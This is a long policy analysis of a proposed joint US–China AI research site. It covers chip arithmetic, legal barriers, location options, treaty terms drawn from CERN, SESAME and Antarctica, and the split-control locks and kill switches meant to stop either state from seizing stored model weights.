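For two equal partners, that share is a third. If one partner has five times as many chips as the other, the share is 5/11, or about 45 per cent, and it approaches one half as the gap grows. The larger partner has much less to worry about than the smaller one. In the five-to-one case, the laboratory has more chips than the smaller partner keeps at home once each gives more than a seventh. The country with fewer chips, presumably China, would therefore need to know in some detail how many chips the other had kept,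 and the United States would have to let it find out.

Even these figures are too favourable to the laboratory. They are based on a secret project that starts from nothing, but each government would receive the joint model and could continue training it in private. It could use its half of the inference compute for this, since chips that can run a model can usually help to train one. Because the joint model would already contain the results of a large shared effort, a small amount of secret training might be enough for one government to get ahead.

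Goldstein and Salib could reply that a large data centre is hard to hide, and that people would notice if a country's best researchers stayed away from the best-paid laboratory in the world. Both points are fair, and a large secret project would be risky. But the plan then relies on each country being able to monitor the other's data centres, and governments that can do that could also enforce simpler agreements, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The joint laboratory would add to verification but could not replace it.

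### Belfield's objection

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge called a US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), some months before Goldstein and Salib's article. He argues that rivals can work together at CERN, on the ITER fusion reactor and on the International Space Station because these are mainly scientific projects with little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal of military use and may be a vital strategic asset. He also considers the risk of spying and model theft very high.

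Belfield would rather see the United States build frontier AI with its allies and with private companies, much as it developed the F-35 fighter. The F-35's partner countries fall into tiers based on how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies may bid for and how early it gets its aircraft. An AI project on this model could draw on Dutch and East Asian firms in the chip supply chain, and on researchers from Britain and Canada. He does not rule out dealing with rivals at some point, since the last phase of his plan is headed "Agreements with adversaries".

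His objection is convincing against OpenSeek, which would contain the models and training methods that both countries most want to protect. It is much less convincing against a site that studies small models and open weights, because the files a spy might take are already public. An intelligence officer could still try to recruit researchers there, but could do the same at any academic conference. Belfield's point about military use is also weaker than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on measuring nuclear explosions.

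Whether a joint project would be *desirable* is harder to settle. Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, but he does not score a US–China project. He gives national projects the lowest scores for being peaceful and non-adversarial, because other states might fear them and respond by racing or threatening conflict. China could fear an American-led alliance in the same way. Belfield thinks an alliance could signal its intentions better than a single country could. This may be true, but American alliances have seldom reassured China. His allied project is clearly better than a joint one if the main danger is that an authoritarian government obtains the most powerful AI systems, but it does little to help if the main danger is a preventive attack by the side that is losing.

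### What each purpose would require

Much of this disagreement goes away once a planner says which of the three purposes the site would serve. The table lists what two governments would need in place for each one.

| Precondition | Shared safety work | Keeping rivals level | Monopoly on dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for staff to travel and work together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
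| Export licences for chips | For a modest number | For the largest stock in the world | For the largest stock in the world |
| Frontier models and training methods from companies | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable knowledge of the other side's chips elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal limits on AI development at home | No | Not necessarily | Yes, with inspections |
| Consent of other countries | The host state only | The host state, and probably chip suppliers | Every country able to train a frontier model |
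| Harm to an honest partner if the other cheats | Small | It falls behind | It falls behind after closing its own laboratories |

A monopoly needs far more than the other two. Both governments would have to stop their own companies from doing the most profitable work in the industry, prove to each other that they had done so, and persuade or force every other capable country to follow. In late 2026, neither government was close to doing this. President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A ban has some support in Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. But the Chinese advisers in Hong Kong were no more willing to slow down than Trump was.

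Cheating would also do less harm at a site for shared safety work. If one partner learned a method for detecting deception and contributed nothing in return, the other would lose only some money and some of its researchers' time, which is much less damaging than the theft of a deposited frontier model.

A monopoly and a joint frontier laboratory would both first require equipment for counting an opponent's chips and computing jobs, which a modest site could develop. Governments that hope for either one day would therefore still have reason to start with the smaller project.

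### Laws that stand in the way

Their own countries' laws would restrict even willing leaders. American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Meeting in a neutral country would not avoid the controls. However, the rules exempt published information and most basic research that scientists intend to publish. Work on open-weight models would therefore be fairly easy to arrange, while work on a company's secret weights or training methods could need a licence.

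Export controls on chips are a more immediate problem. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A joint-custody site would be a data centre in a third country where Chinese researchers used American chips, which is almost exactly what the new rule is meant to prevent. Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggested as a location, is one of the countries where shipments now need a licence.

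An American president who wanted the site could probably have the department license it without a new law. Trump has also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A site might therefore get its licence more easily if it accepted slightly older chips, which would be good enough for most work on small and open models.

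Congress could block the project more firmly with a law like the *Wolf Amendment*. Since 2011, this clause in annual spending laws has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress in advance that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. It did this in 2023 so that NASA-funded researchers could apply to study rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon.

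The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's bilateral work with China. No equivalent clause covers AI safety, but one would be simple to write. The spending bill that funds NASA also funds the Commerce Department, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models. One added sentence could keep that centre out of a joint site, and the site's supporters would have to defeat it every year. The Wolf Amendment still lets American and Chinese scientists meet in multinational projects, so a site with several member states would be safer from a similar ban than one with only two.

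China's Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules require a government security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as important. Training data and incident records useful to safety researchers could easily qualify. China also requires permission to export technologies on a official list, and in 2020 it added several AI techniques to that list, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users.

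China's limits on travel are less formal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A neutral location might ease worries about arrest or pressure on American soil, but not the worry about secrets, so the Chinese government would probably choose the staff itself and might not send its best people. American researchers could then end up working with officials told to listen and say little.

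### A test that worked and a moon mission that did not

Two Cold War offers of technical cooperation suggest what makes an agreement possible. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The American government delayed ratifying it for years, partly because experts disagreed about how well they could measure Soviet explosions from far away. Seismometers record ground shaking, but the strength of the signal also depends on the local rock. The Soviets preferred seismometers, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable beside the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

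The two governments settled the argument with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The teams used both methods at both sites so they could compare the results. In 1990, the governments agreed on new rules for checking the treaty, which finally entered into force that December.

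Several things made this easier. The scientists had one question to answer, and the answer would decide whether an existing treaty could go ahead. Both countries had been building nuclear weapons for decades, and a visitor could measure an explosion without seeing the bomb's design. Each side gave the other the same access it received. An American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had also arranged a smaller trial run, agreeing in 1986 to place American seismometers near Semipalatinsk without waiting for a treaty.

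The closest match to the 1988 experiment at an AI site would be a trial of a compute counter, in which both sides compared its reading with the true figure. But in 1988 each country let the other into its own test site for a limited time, and two governments that wanted only to test a compute counter could do the same without a shared site.

In September 1963, President John F. Kennedy proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, two years earlier. The Soviet government never accepted the offer. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had feared the Americans would learn how weak the Soviet missile force was, because the same rockets launched spacecraft and warheads. Sergei also claimed that his father was coming round to the idea by the autumn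 of 1963. That claim rests on Sergei's memory alone, and it could not be tested because Kennedy was murdered that November.

Kennedy also faced opposition in Congress, which added a clause to NASA's budget forbidding it to spend money on a joint lunar landing with any other country unless Congress agreed. Like the Wolf Amendment, which came almost half a century later, the clause was aimed at a president's offer to a communist rival.

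The joint moon mission would have required each country to give the other access to its most sensitive rockets and to give up the prestige of arriving first. American and Soviet crews did meet in orbit in the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, but by then the Americans had already won the race to the Moon. Each country flew its own spacecraft, and the engineers had to share little beyond what they needed to dock safely. OpenSeek resembles Kennedy's proposal because it would have two rivals merge the programmes in which they compete most fiercely. A small safety site is more like the nuclear experiment, at least as long as nobody brings a secret model into it.

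### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times between May and November 2026. Their September meeting in Washington led to the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue.

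The choice of negotiators matters more than the name. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to a Commerce Ministry statement carried in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Both men are senior enough to make decisions, but they also negotiate over tariffs and trade, so a quarrel about these could interrupt the work on safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

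Even the incident channel, a much smaller project than a laboratory, will take some work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and they would probably need to hire technical staff. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A joint site would have the same difficulty protecting information every day.

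The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This aim comes closer to joint research. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures.

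Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that this promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. A spoken understanding may be useful between leaders who get on well, but a site with shared locks and guards would need a written agreement that stayed in force after both had left office.

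The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

American complaints about copying would make a joint laboratory harder to defend in Washington. In January 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called *distillation*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing the same to Claude on a large scale. Distillation requires only asking a model many questions, so it would remain possible at a site where the weights were locked away and researchers used an API. The site could limit the number of questions and keep the answers inside the building, but critics in Congress would still ask why an American company should put its model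 there.

China did not immediately retaliate against the chip rule. On 24 November, it extended its pause on export restrictions for several minerals that American industry needs. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it still had many options. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If their officials begin to exchange testing methods, they could naturally add a joint trial on an openly released model. The trial would not require secret weights, new laws or limits on either country's companies, and it is probably about as much as the two governments could agree to now.

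## Choosing the location and its legal status

The two teams could run a joint trial in a rented university laboratory and take their equipment home a few weeks later, but a permanent site needs to be somewhere both governments would still trust during a crisis over Taiwan.

The site would have to meet three conditions. Neither partner should have forces so much closer than the other's that it could seize the site before anyone could respond. The host state should be able to refuse if one partner presses it to seize the site. Staff, food and spare parts should keep arriving during disputes between the partners. The first and third conditions conflict because places far from any military forces tend to be far from ports too.

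A host country equally distant from the United States and China could still take the site for itself. Djibouti, a small country at the mouth of the Red Sea, has a large American base and China's first official overseas base, roughly 10 kilometres apart. But in 2018 its government seized a container terminal from the Dubai company that ran it, and kept it even though arbitrators in London ruled for the company several times.

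### Five kinds of location

None of the proposals described so far compares real places, so the ratings below are reasoned guesses. Mauritius is only an example of a small island state outside the main alliances.

| Location | Nearest American and Chinese forces | Host's ability to resist pressure | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased island, such as Mauritius | American about 2,150 km away on Diego Garcia, Chinese about 3,900 km away in Djibouti | Weak | Slow, by sea and air |
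| Singapore | American in Singapore itself, Chinese about 1,000 km away at Ream in Cambodia | Fairly strong | Excellent |
| Inland neutral site, such as Geneva | American about 375 km away at Ramstein in Germany, Chinese about 5,200 km away in Djibouti | Strong against soldiers, weaker against tariffs | Good, but only through neighbouring countries |
| Ship or platform | Whichever navy is closest that day | Depends on the flag state or coastal state | Regular deliveries, if the weather allows |
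| Antarctica | No combat forces | No host state | Very poor in winter |

These are straight-line distances, and ships and aircraft can move closer. Travel time matters more than distance. A military transport plane flying at 800 kilometres an hour would take half an hour to reach Geneva from Ramstein and six and a half hours from Djibouti. For Mauritius, the two sides' flight times would differ by only about two hours.

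**Singapore** appealed to Hausenloy and colleagues partly because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The American navy has run a logistics command there since 1992, and American warships and patrol aircraft visit in rotation. China paid to rebuild the Cambodian naval base at Ream, where Chinese personnel now work, though China and Cambodia deny that it is a Chinese base. The Americans in Singapore mostly handle supplies and could hardly seize a guarded compound from the country's well-equipped forces, so the danger is pressure on the government. In 2016, for example, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and kept them for two months. Space is another difficulty, because Singapore is about half the size of London and has several military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements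 About AI Development* advises against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see too much.

**Switzerland** has no foreign bases, but NATO members surround most of it, and an American parachute brigade is based in Vicenza, Italy, about 425 kilometres from Geneva. An American attack on Geneva is hard to imagine, but economic pressure is easier to imagine, since the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed to lower it only after Switzerland promised large investments. Chinese officials would also remember Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to governments around the world and was trusted partly because it was Swiss. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read the messages.

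**An island leased from Mauritius** would make it easy to see who is coming, but Mauritius has about 1.3 million people and no army, so it could not stop either partner. Its neutrality is also uncertain because it may become the landlord of an American base. Under a treaty signed in May 2025, Britain would give Mauritius the archipelago around Diego Garcia and lease the base there back for 99 years. A host may also end a lease early, or a strong tenant may refuse to leave. The United States has held Guantánamo Bay in Cuba since 1903 under a lease with no end date, although the Cuban government wants the land back and refuses to cash the rent cheques.

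**Antarctica** has no host government to pressure, because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside all claims to territory there. The treaty bans military bases but lets soldiers support research, and American military aircraft fly supplies to McMurdo, the continent's largest station. China opened a station about 340 kilometres from McMurdo in 2024, so the two countries' presence is reasonably balanced. However, a broken part could leave the machines idle for much of the winter. Treaty members also promise to share scientific results from Antarctica as far as they can, which would not suit a site that has to keep some of its work secret.

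### Why open water is not beyond the law

In 2000, the company HavenCo tried to run a data centre beyond the reach of governments. It used Sealand, a wartime gun platform about 12 kilometres off the English coast, whose owners call it an independent country. No state recognises it, and Britain had extended its territorial waters past the platform in 1987. HavenCo found few customers and had closed by 2008. In 1978, a German business associate of Sealand's owner had sent armed men, who seized the platform and took the owner's son prisoner. The owner soon recaptured it using a helicopter.

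A platform or ship outside one state's territory is still subject to some state's law. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets the rules according to distance from land. A coastal state's territory can extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from shore. Its exclusive economic zone can extend from there to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). The coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands in this zone, so builders need its permission and its customs, immigration and safety laws apply. The same rule covers the continental shelf, which can extend further. An artificial island has no territorial waters of its own, only a safety zone normally limited to 500 metres, so a foreign warship could lawfully wait within sight of it.

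On the high seas, beyond these zones, any state may build an artificial island, but none may claim the surrounding water. People on the island would normally be subject to the law of the state that built or registered it. The water is usually thousands of metres deep, which makes a ship more practical than an artificial island.

A ship must sail under one state's flag, and on the high seas that state has almost exclusive jurisdiction over it. Other states may treat a ship that switches between two flags for convenience as stateless, and any warship may board a stateless ship. A joint American and Chinese research vessel therefore could not fly both flags. The partners could register it in a third country, but either partner could then put pressure on that country, just as it could on a host state on land. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not rule out ships that fly the flag of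 the United Nations or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. That might suit a site under an international body, if the body agreed to take it on.

National laws can also apply to people and companies abroad. American citizens at sea can still break American law, and so can the company that runs their computers. Veld and Baker (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often foreign authorities could have power over them through the operator's nationality. They conclude that a country is not guaranteed control of a data centre on its own soil if a foreign company runs it. A joint site should therefore have an operator independent of both partners' companies, wherever the site is.

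Enforcement is a bigger problem than gaps in the law. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts most of its rules as binding custom. China has ratified it, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling that its construction at Mischief Reef, in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, was unlawful, and it still holds the reef. In December 2016, Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines. They returned it five days later, which would be plenty of time to copy a set of model weights.

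### How CERN and SESAME deal with politics

SESAME, a particle accelerator near Amman in Jordan, is the best example of enemies sharing a laboratory. It produces intense beams of light for studying materials, and its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Its director, Khaled Toukan, said in The Irish Times' *Synchotron shines a light in the darkness of the Middle East* that Jordan works as the host because citizens of all these countries can go there. Jordan is not neutral, since it works closely with the American military, but for a laboratory without secrets, whether members' citizens can get visas may matter more than the host's neutrality.

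SESAME has kept running through wars between its members. In The National's *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (2026), a former SESAME president recalls that its most serious political crisis came in May 2010, when Israeli commandos intercepted a Turkish ship carrying aid to Gaza while the governing council was meeting in Cairo. The Turkish delegate calmed the meeting.

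Funding problems have lasted longer. Sanctions have prevented Iran from paying its share, and it now owes $10.5 million in regular contributions to the centre, whose annual budget is $6.6 million. American sanctions could similarly disrupt funding for a joint AI site if they covered a Chinese company or institute that was helping to pay for it. The partners would need to exempt the site's payments from sanctions in advance, both in the treaty and in their own laws.

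CERN worked with Russian scientists throughout the Cold War but cut most of its links with them after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its council decided not to renew the agreement that let scientists from Russian institutions work there. There had been around 800 of them at the peak, and Russia had been supplying equipment for an upgrade of the main collider. CERN could continue without Russia's contributions because it has 25 member states. A site with two members would have to close if one left. This is a good reason to include several neutral states with their own money and staff.

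### What the founding treaty must contain

The partners would need a treaty between themselves and a separate agreement with the host state. CERN has both. Its members signed a convention in 1953, and it has host agreements with Switzerland from 1955 and France from 1965, according to the preamble to a later protocol published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2007). ITER's founding agreement is a useful checklist of other terms to settle, with separate articles on immunities, liability, decommissioning, non-proliferation, disputes and withdrawal.

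**Inviolable premises.** Swiss officials may not enter CERN's premises without its consent. A joint AI site should likewise require both partners' consent before officials enter, except for firefighters. CERN's grounds cross the border into France. The Swiss government's *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN on mutual support* (2016) describes an agreement that lets emergency services respond faster there. An AI site could also straddle a border so that neither host could seize all of it, but the partners would have two governments to satisfy.

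Inviolability protects a site legally but not physically. Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 with their government's support, although international law forbade it. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to free the hostages, but they were held for 444 days in total. CERN's agreements also deal mainly with interference by host states, while the greater risk to a joint-custody site comes from its own partners. The treaty should therefore forbid either partner from sending forces to the site for any reason, including a claimed rescue of its staff.

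**Immunity for staff and equipment.** Host police should be unable to arrest researchers for their official work or search their computers. The *Statutes of the International Centre for Synchrotron-Light for Experimental Science and Applications* (SESAME), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commit members not to influence the staff in their duties. The AI site would need more than this commitment, because a government might reward a researcher who stole model weights for it. The site's management should be able to waive immunity, and each government should promise to prosecute its own researchers for theft. Such promises would be hard to enforce, so the treaty should also let the other partner suspend work at once.

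**Ownership.** SESAME's members did not have to pay until Jordan had promised the land and buildings and Germany had promised parts from an old accelerator. The AI partners could do the same, with neither side having to pay until the other had delivered its equipment. CERN leases land from both of its host countries, according to its list of legal texts. The AI site's organisation could also lease its land, while owning the buildings and power station. American chips would be easier to license if they stayed on loan and had to be returned to the United States at the end. The treaty must also settle what happens to each set of weights when the site closes, since the partners cannot divide a file between them as they could divide equipment.

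The Antarctic Treaty sets the strongest precedent for inspection. Any voting member may send observers, who have complete access at any time to every station and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. Members must also tell one another about expeditions in advance. At a joint AI site, both partners should have the same right to enter every room, count chips and look for hidden cables, but neither should be able to connect its own devices to machines that hold model weights. The host would want a narrower right to check that nobody was making weapons.

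**Liability for accidents.** Space law offers a better model here than the rules of any laboratory. Under a 1972 convention, if two states launch a spacecraft together, a victim can claim compensation for all the damage it does from either state. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for. A host state would want both AI partners to accept the same joint liability, because an accident would probably hurt its citizens first. The host would also want a say in safety. *Tripartite agreement*, between France, Switzerland and CERN, covers radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities, and a host could ask for a similar agreement covering the power station.

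Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, the convention that established CERN, requires members to take disputes about the convention to the International Court of Justice if the governing council cannot settle them, unless they agree on another method. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept such a rule for a joint site. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case brought by Nicaragua, and China does not accept it either. A court would also take years to decide whether a disk could leave the building. A small panel of engineers from neutral countries could decide technical questions within days, and everything in dispute would stay where it was until they did.

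CERN and SESAME can each move their headquarters by a two-thirds vote. With only two equal partners, a vote could not settle a disagreement, so either partner could block a move unless the treaty named a second location in advance.

### The Gulf enrichment proposals

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a shared uranium enrichment plant, an arrangement quite similar to a joint-custody site. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel power stations, but the same process can make material for bombs if it is taken much further. Several countries would have run the plant together and watched one another, so that Iran could have fuel without being able to make a bomb in secret.

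Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a version of this idea on 11 May, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as partners (Sharifi, *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, 2025). On 31 May, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff sent Iran a written offer based on a regional consortium. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Iran would build no new enrichment facilities, stop developing centrifuges and shut down its underground plants for an agreed period. The offer left the shared plant's location unclear.

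Omani and Saudi officials suggested an island in the Persian Gulf. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) explain in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that the idea was attractive because Iran could say it was still enriching uranium, while the United States could say the enrichment was not happening on Iranian soil. The physicist Frank von Hippel had proposed an island about a decade earlier, according to Responsible Statecraft.

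The compromise could work only as long as the island was left unnamed. Iranian negotiators planned to suggest Kish or Qeshm, which Iran already holds, while the American government said the plant could not be in Iran. In *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025), a senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium outside the country was "certainly doomed to fail". An Iranian lawmaker quoted in Naharnet's *Outline is emerging of US offer to Iran in high-stakes nuclear negotiations* thought the island was meant to keep the plant under American control.

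Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American offer on 4 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites nine days later. In early 2026, an Iranian official said Iran would consider a regional consortium as part of a deal, The Jerusalem Post reported. But the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, less than 48 hours after the third round of a new series of talks, according to Davenport's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026).

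Later proposals were mostly about moving the uranium that Iran already had. The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that in September Iran offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium and send it to a third party. Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* describes a draft agreement that also included transfer to a third country, or dilution, with China as a possible guarantor. The two sides had not reached a settlement, and nobody had built the shared plant.

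Location was only one cause of the failure, alongside sanctions and Iran's insistence on its right to enrich uranium. Iran was also being asked to give up its own enrichment eventually. A site for shared safety work would not restrict American and Chinese laboratories at home, so neither government would have the same reason to insist on hosting it. If the site had a monopoly on dangerous development, both countries would have to give up that work at home, and the dispute over location would return.

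### What changes when the site holds secret weights

The hardest part of the problem is that a government could seize a frontier model and carry it away on a few disks. All these precedents avoid it. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results available, and SESAME's statutes forbid secret research altogether. A government that seized SESAME would get an accelerator 133 metres around that it could not easily move, and about fifty machines of the same general kind exist worldwide.

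Antarctic inspections work partly because the stations have few secrets. At an AI site, an inspector who got too close to the weights could leak them. Uranium is also dangerous and worth stealing, but inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, and if that material moved to another country, Iran would no longer have it. Moving model weights doesn't give the same assurance, because no inspector can prove that nobody has copied them.

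Geneva or Singapore, with a host agreement like CERN's, would therefore be good enough for research on small or openly released models. Planners should choose between them mainly on visas, supplies and chip licences. If companies later deposited secret weights, a distant location could offer at most a few hours' warning, in which staff could lock the machines or destroy what was on them.

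## Arranging control so that neither side can take the site

A few hours' warning helps only if people at the site can act on it and the government behind the attack can't stop them. Planners need to understand when a seizure would be tempting before they can choose equipment and rules that make it less tempting.

### When seizure pays

A government that is thinking about seizing the site has to weigh several things. Call *p* the chance that it ends up with something usable, such as a working copy of a model, and *V* the value of that prize. *C* is the cost of the attempt, including whatever the other partner does in return, and *W* is what the government would gain by continuing to cooperate. It gains by seizure when

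*pV* − *C* > *W*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 100, *C* is 10 and *W* is 20. A side then gains by seizing the site only if its chance of success is above 0.3, because 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If the researchers make a breakthrough that raises *V* to 300, the threshold falls to 0.1.

So the site becomes less stable as it succeeds. To restore the old threshold of 0.3, the partners would have to raise *C* and *W* together from 30 to 90. Cooperation becomes more valuable after a breakthrough, since both sides can use the results, but a government that takes the site gets the results and denies them to its rival.

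The temptation also grows when relations go bad. A government that expects the partnership to collapse anyway has little cooperation left to lose, so *W* is close to zero. With *V* at 300 and *C* at 10, it would then have reason to attack if it saw more than one chance in 30 of success. The worst case is therefore a successful laboratory in a failing partnership. A site that studies openly released models is much less tempting to seize. If the prize is only some chips worth 15, even certain success would gain the attacker 5 after costs, less than the 20 that cooperation is worth.

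A partner that can't take the site may still be able to wreck it. Suppose it sees a chance *q* that its rival will soon seize the site, which would do it harm *L*, while destroying the site first would cost it *D*. If it waits, it can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*. Destruction is the better choice when

*q* > (*W* + *D*) / (*W* + *L*).

With *W* at 20, *D* at 10 and *L* at 100, the partner would rather destroy the site once it thinks a seizure is more than 25 per cent likely. If a breakthrough raises *L* to 300, the threshold drops to about 9 per cent. This matters most to the partner whose forces are further away. It may be unable to get soldiers to the compound first, but it could still destroy the site with a missile or a bribed technician.

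Governments don't know any of these values and act on estimates that may be wrong. An overconfident general can make *p* look high enough to justify taking the site when it isn't. The formulas are still useful because they show what a planner can change. Lowering *V* by much would mean giving up the research, so most of the effort has to go into lowering *p* and raising *C*.

### Guards, locks and switches

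*Split control* means that an action needs the consent of two or more parties, and that equipment enforces the rule.

Mixed guards are the outermost layer. Every post would have at least one American and one Chinese guard, with light weapons and equal numbers on each side, and perhaps a third guard from a neutral country. An attacker would have to capture or kill the other country's personnel in front of witnesses, which raises *C*, even though the guards couldn't hold off a company of soldiers. The American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin worked the same way during the Cold War. The Soviet army could have overrun them, but only by starting a war with their governments. Guards can also raise the alarm, and every other measure is timed from that alarm. A neutral contingent would also help against a takeover by the host state.

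Inside the fence, two-party locks would protect the server rooms, the store of backup drives and the one machine that can write data to a removable disk. Each door would have two locks in series, one from each partner. American officials wouldn't have to trust the Chinese lock, because their own would keep the door shut. A raiding party with cutting tools could still get through, but the locks would delay it by minutes or perhaps hours, and the staff would need to use that time to remove whatever the raiders came for.

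Opening should take both partners' consent, but either partner should be able to stop the machines alone. If stopping required both, a partner seizing the site would withhold its key. Each partner would therefore install its own cut-off that works independently of the other's.

A cut-off can do different amounts of damage. The mildest version cuts the power and locks the doors, and the partners can reverse it the next day. The next version deletes the usable copies of the weights. A third would damage the chips, for example by burning out fuses inside them, so that they would be useless to an intruder.

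Deletion can be very fast if the weights are encrypted. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes more than eight minutes to overwrite on a single drive at two gigabytes a second. The key that decrypts it may be only 32 bytes long, and a machine can erase that almost instantly, leaving a file that nobody can read. Engineers would have to check that no other copy of the key survives and that the computer's working memory is empty. Ordinary memory chips can hold their contents for some seconds after the power fails, and for longer if chilled.

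Raiders might also surprise the people who are supposed to press the button. A *dead-man's switch* guards against this by requiring a fresh code from each partner every few hours. If a code didn't arrive, the machines would lock themselves and erase the key. Shorter intervals give better protection but cause more accidental shutdowns, since a sick officer or a jammed door could also prevent a code from being sent.

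The partners could tolerate false alarms if each government kept an off-site encrypted backup of the weights that neither could open alone. Deleting the copy at the site would then set work back a few days, so staff would hesitate less before doing it. The danger would shift from the site to the keys, which are easier to guard than a data centre.

Deletion could greatly reduce *p*. Suppose soldiers would have an 80 per cent chance of capturing a usable model if nobody deleted it, and deletion fails one time in ten. Their chance falls to 8 per cent, just under the threshold of 0.1 for the more valuable prize. If deletion fails one time in five, their chance is 16 per cent, and seizure becomes worthwhile again. The deletion system therefore has to be very reliable, even against a partner whose engineers helped design it and who may have tampered with parts before delivery.

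The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan to pool most of the world's frontier chips under an international organisation, takes the single-party cut-off much further. It extends an earlier theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which great powers would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened them. The plan would let a minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, switch off a facility remotely. As a last resort, individual states could bomb it. The facilities would be far from towns so that bombing them would kill few people.

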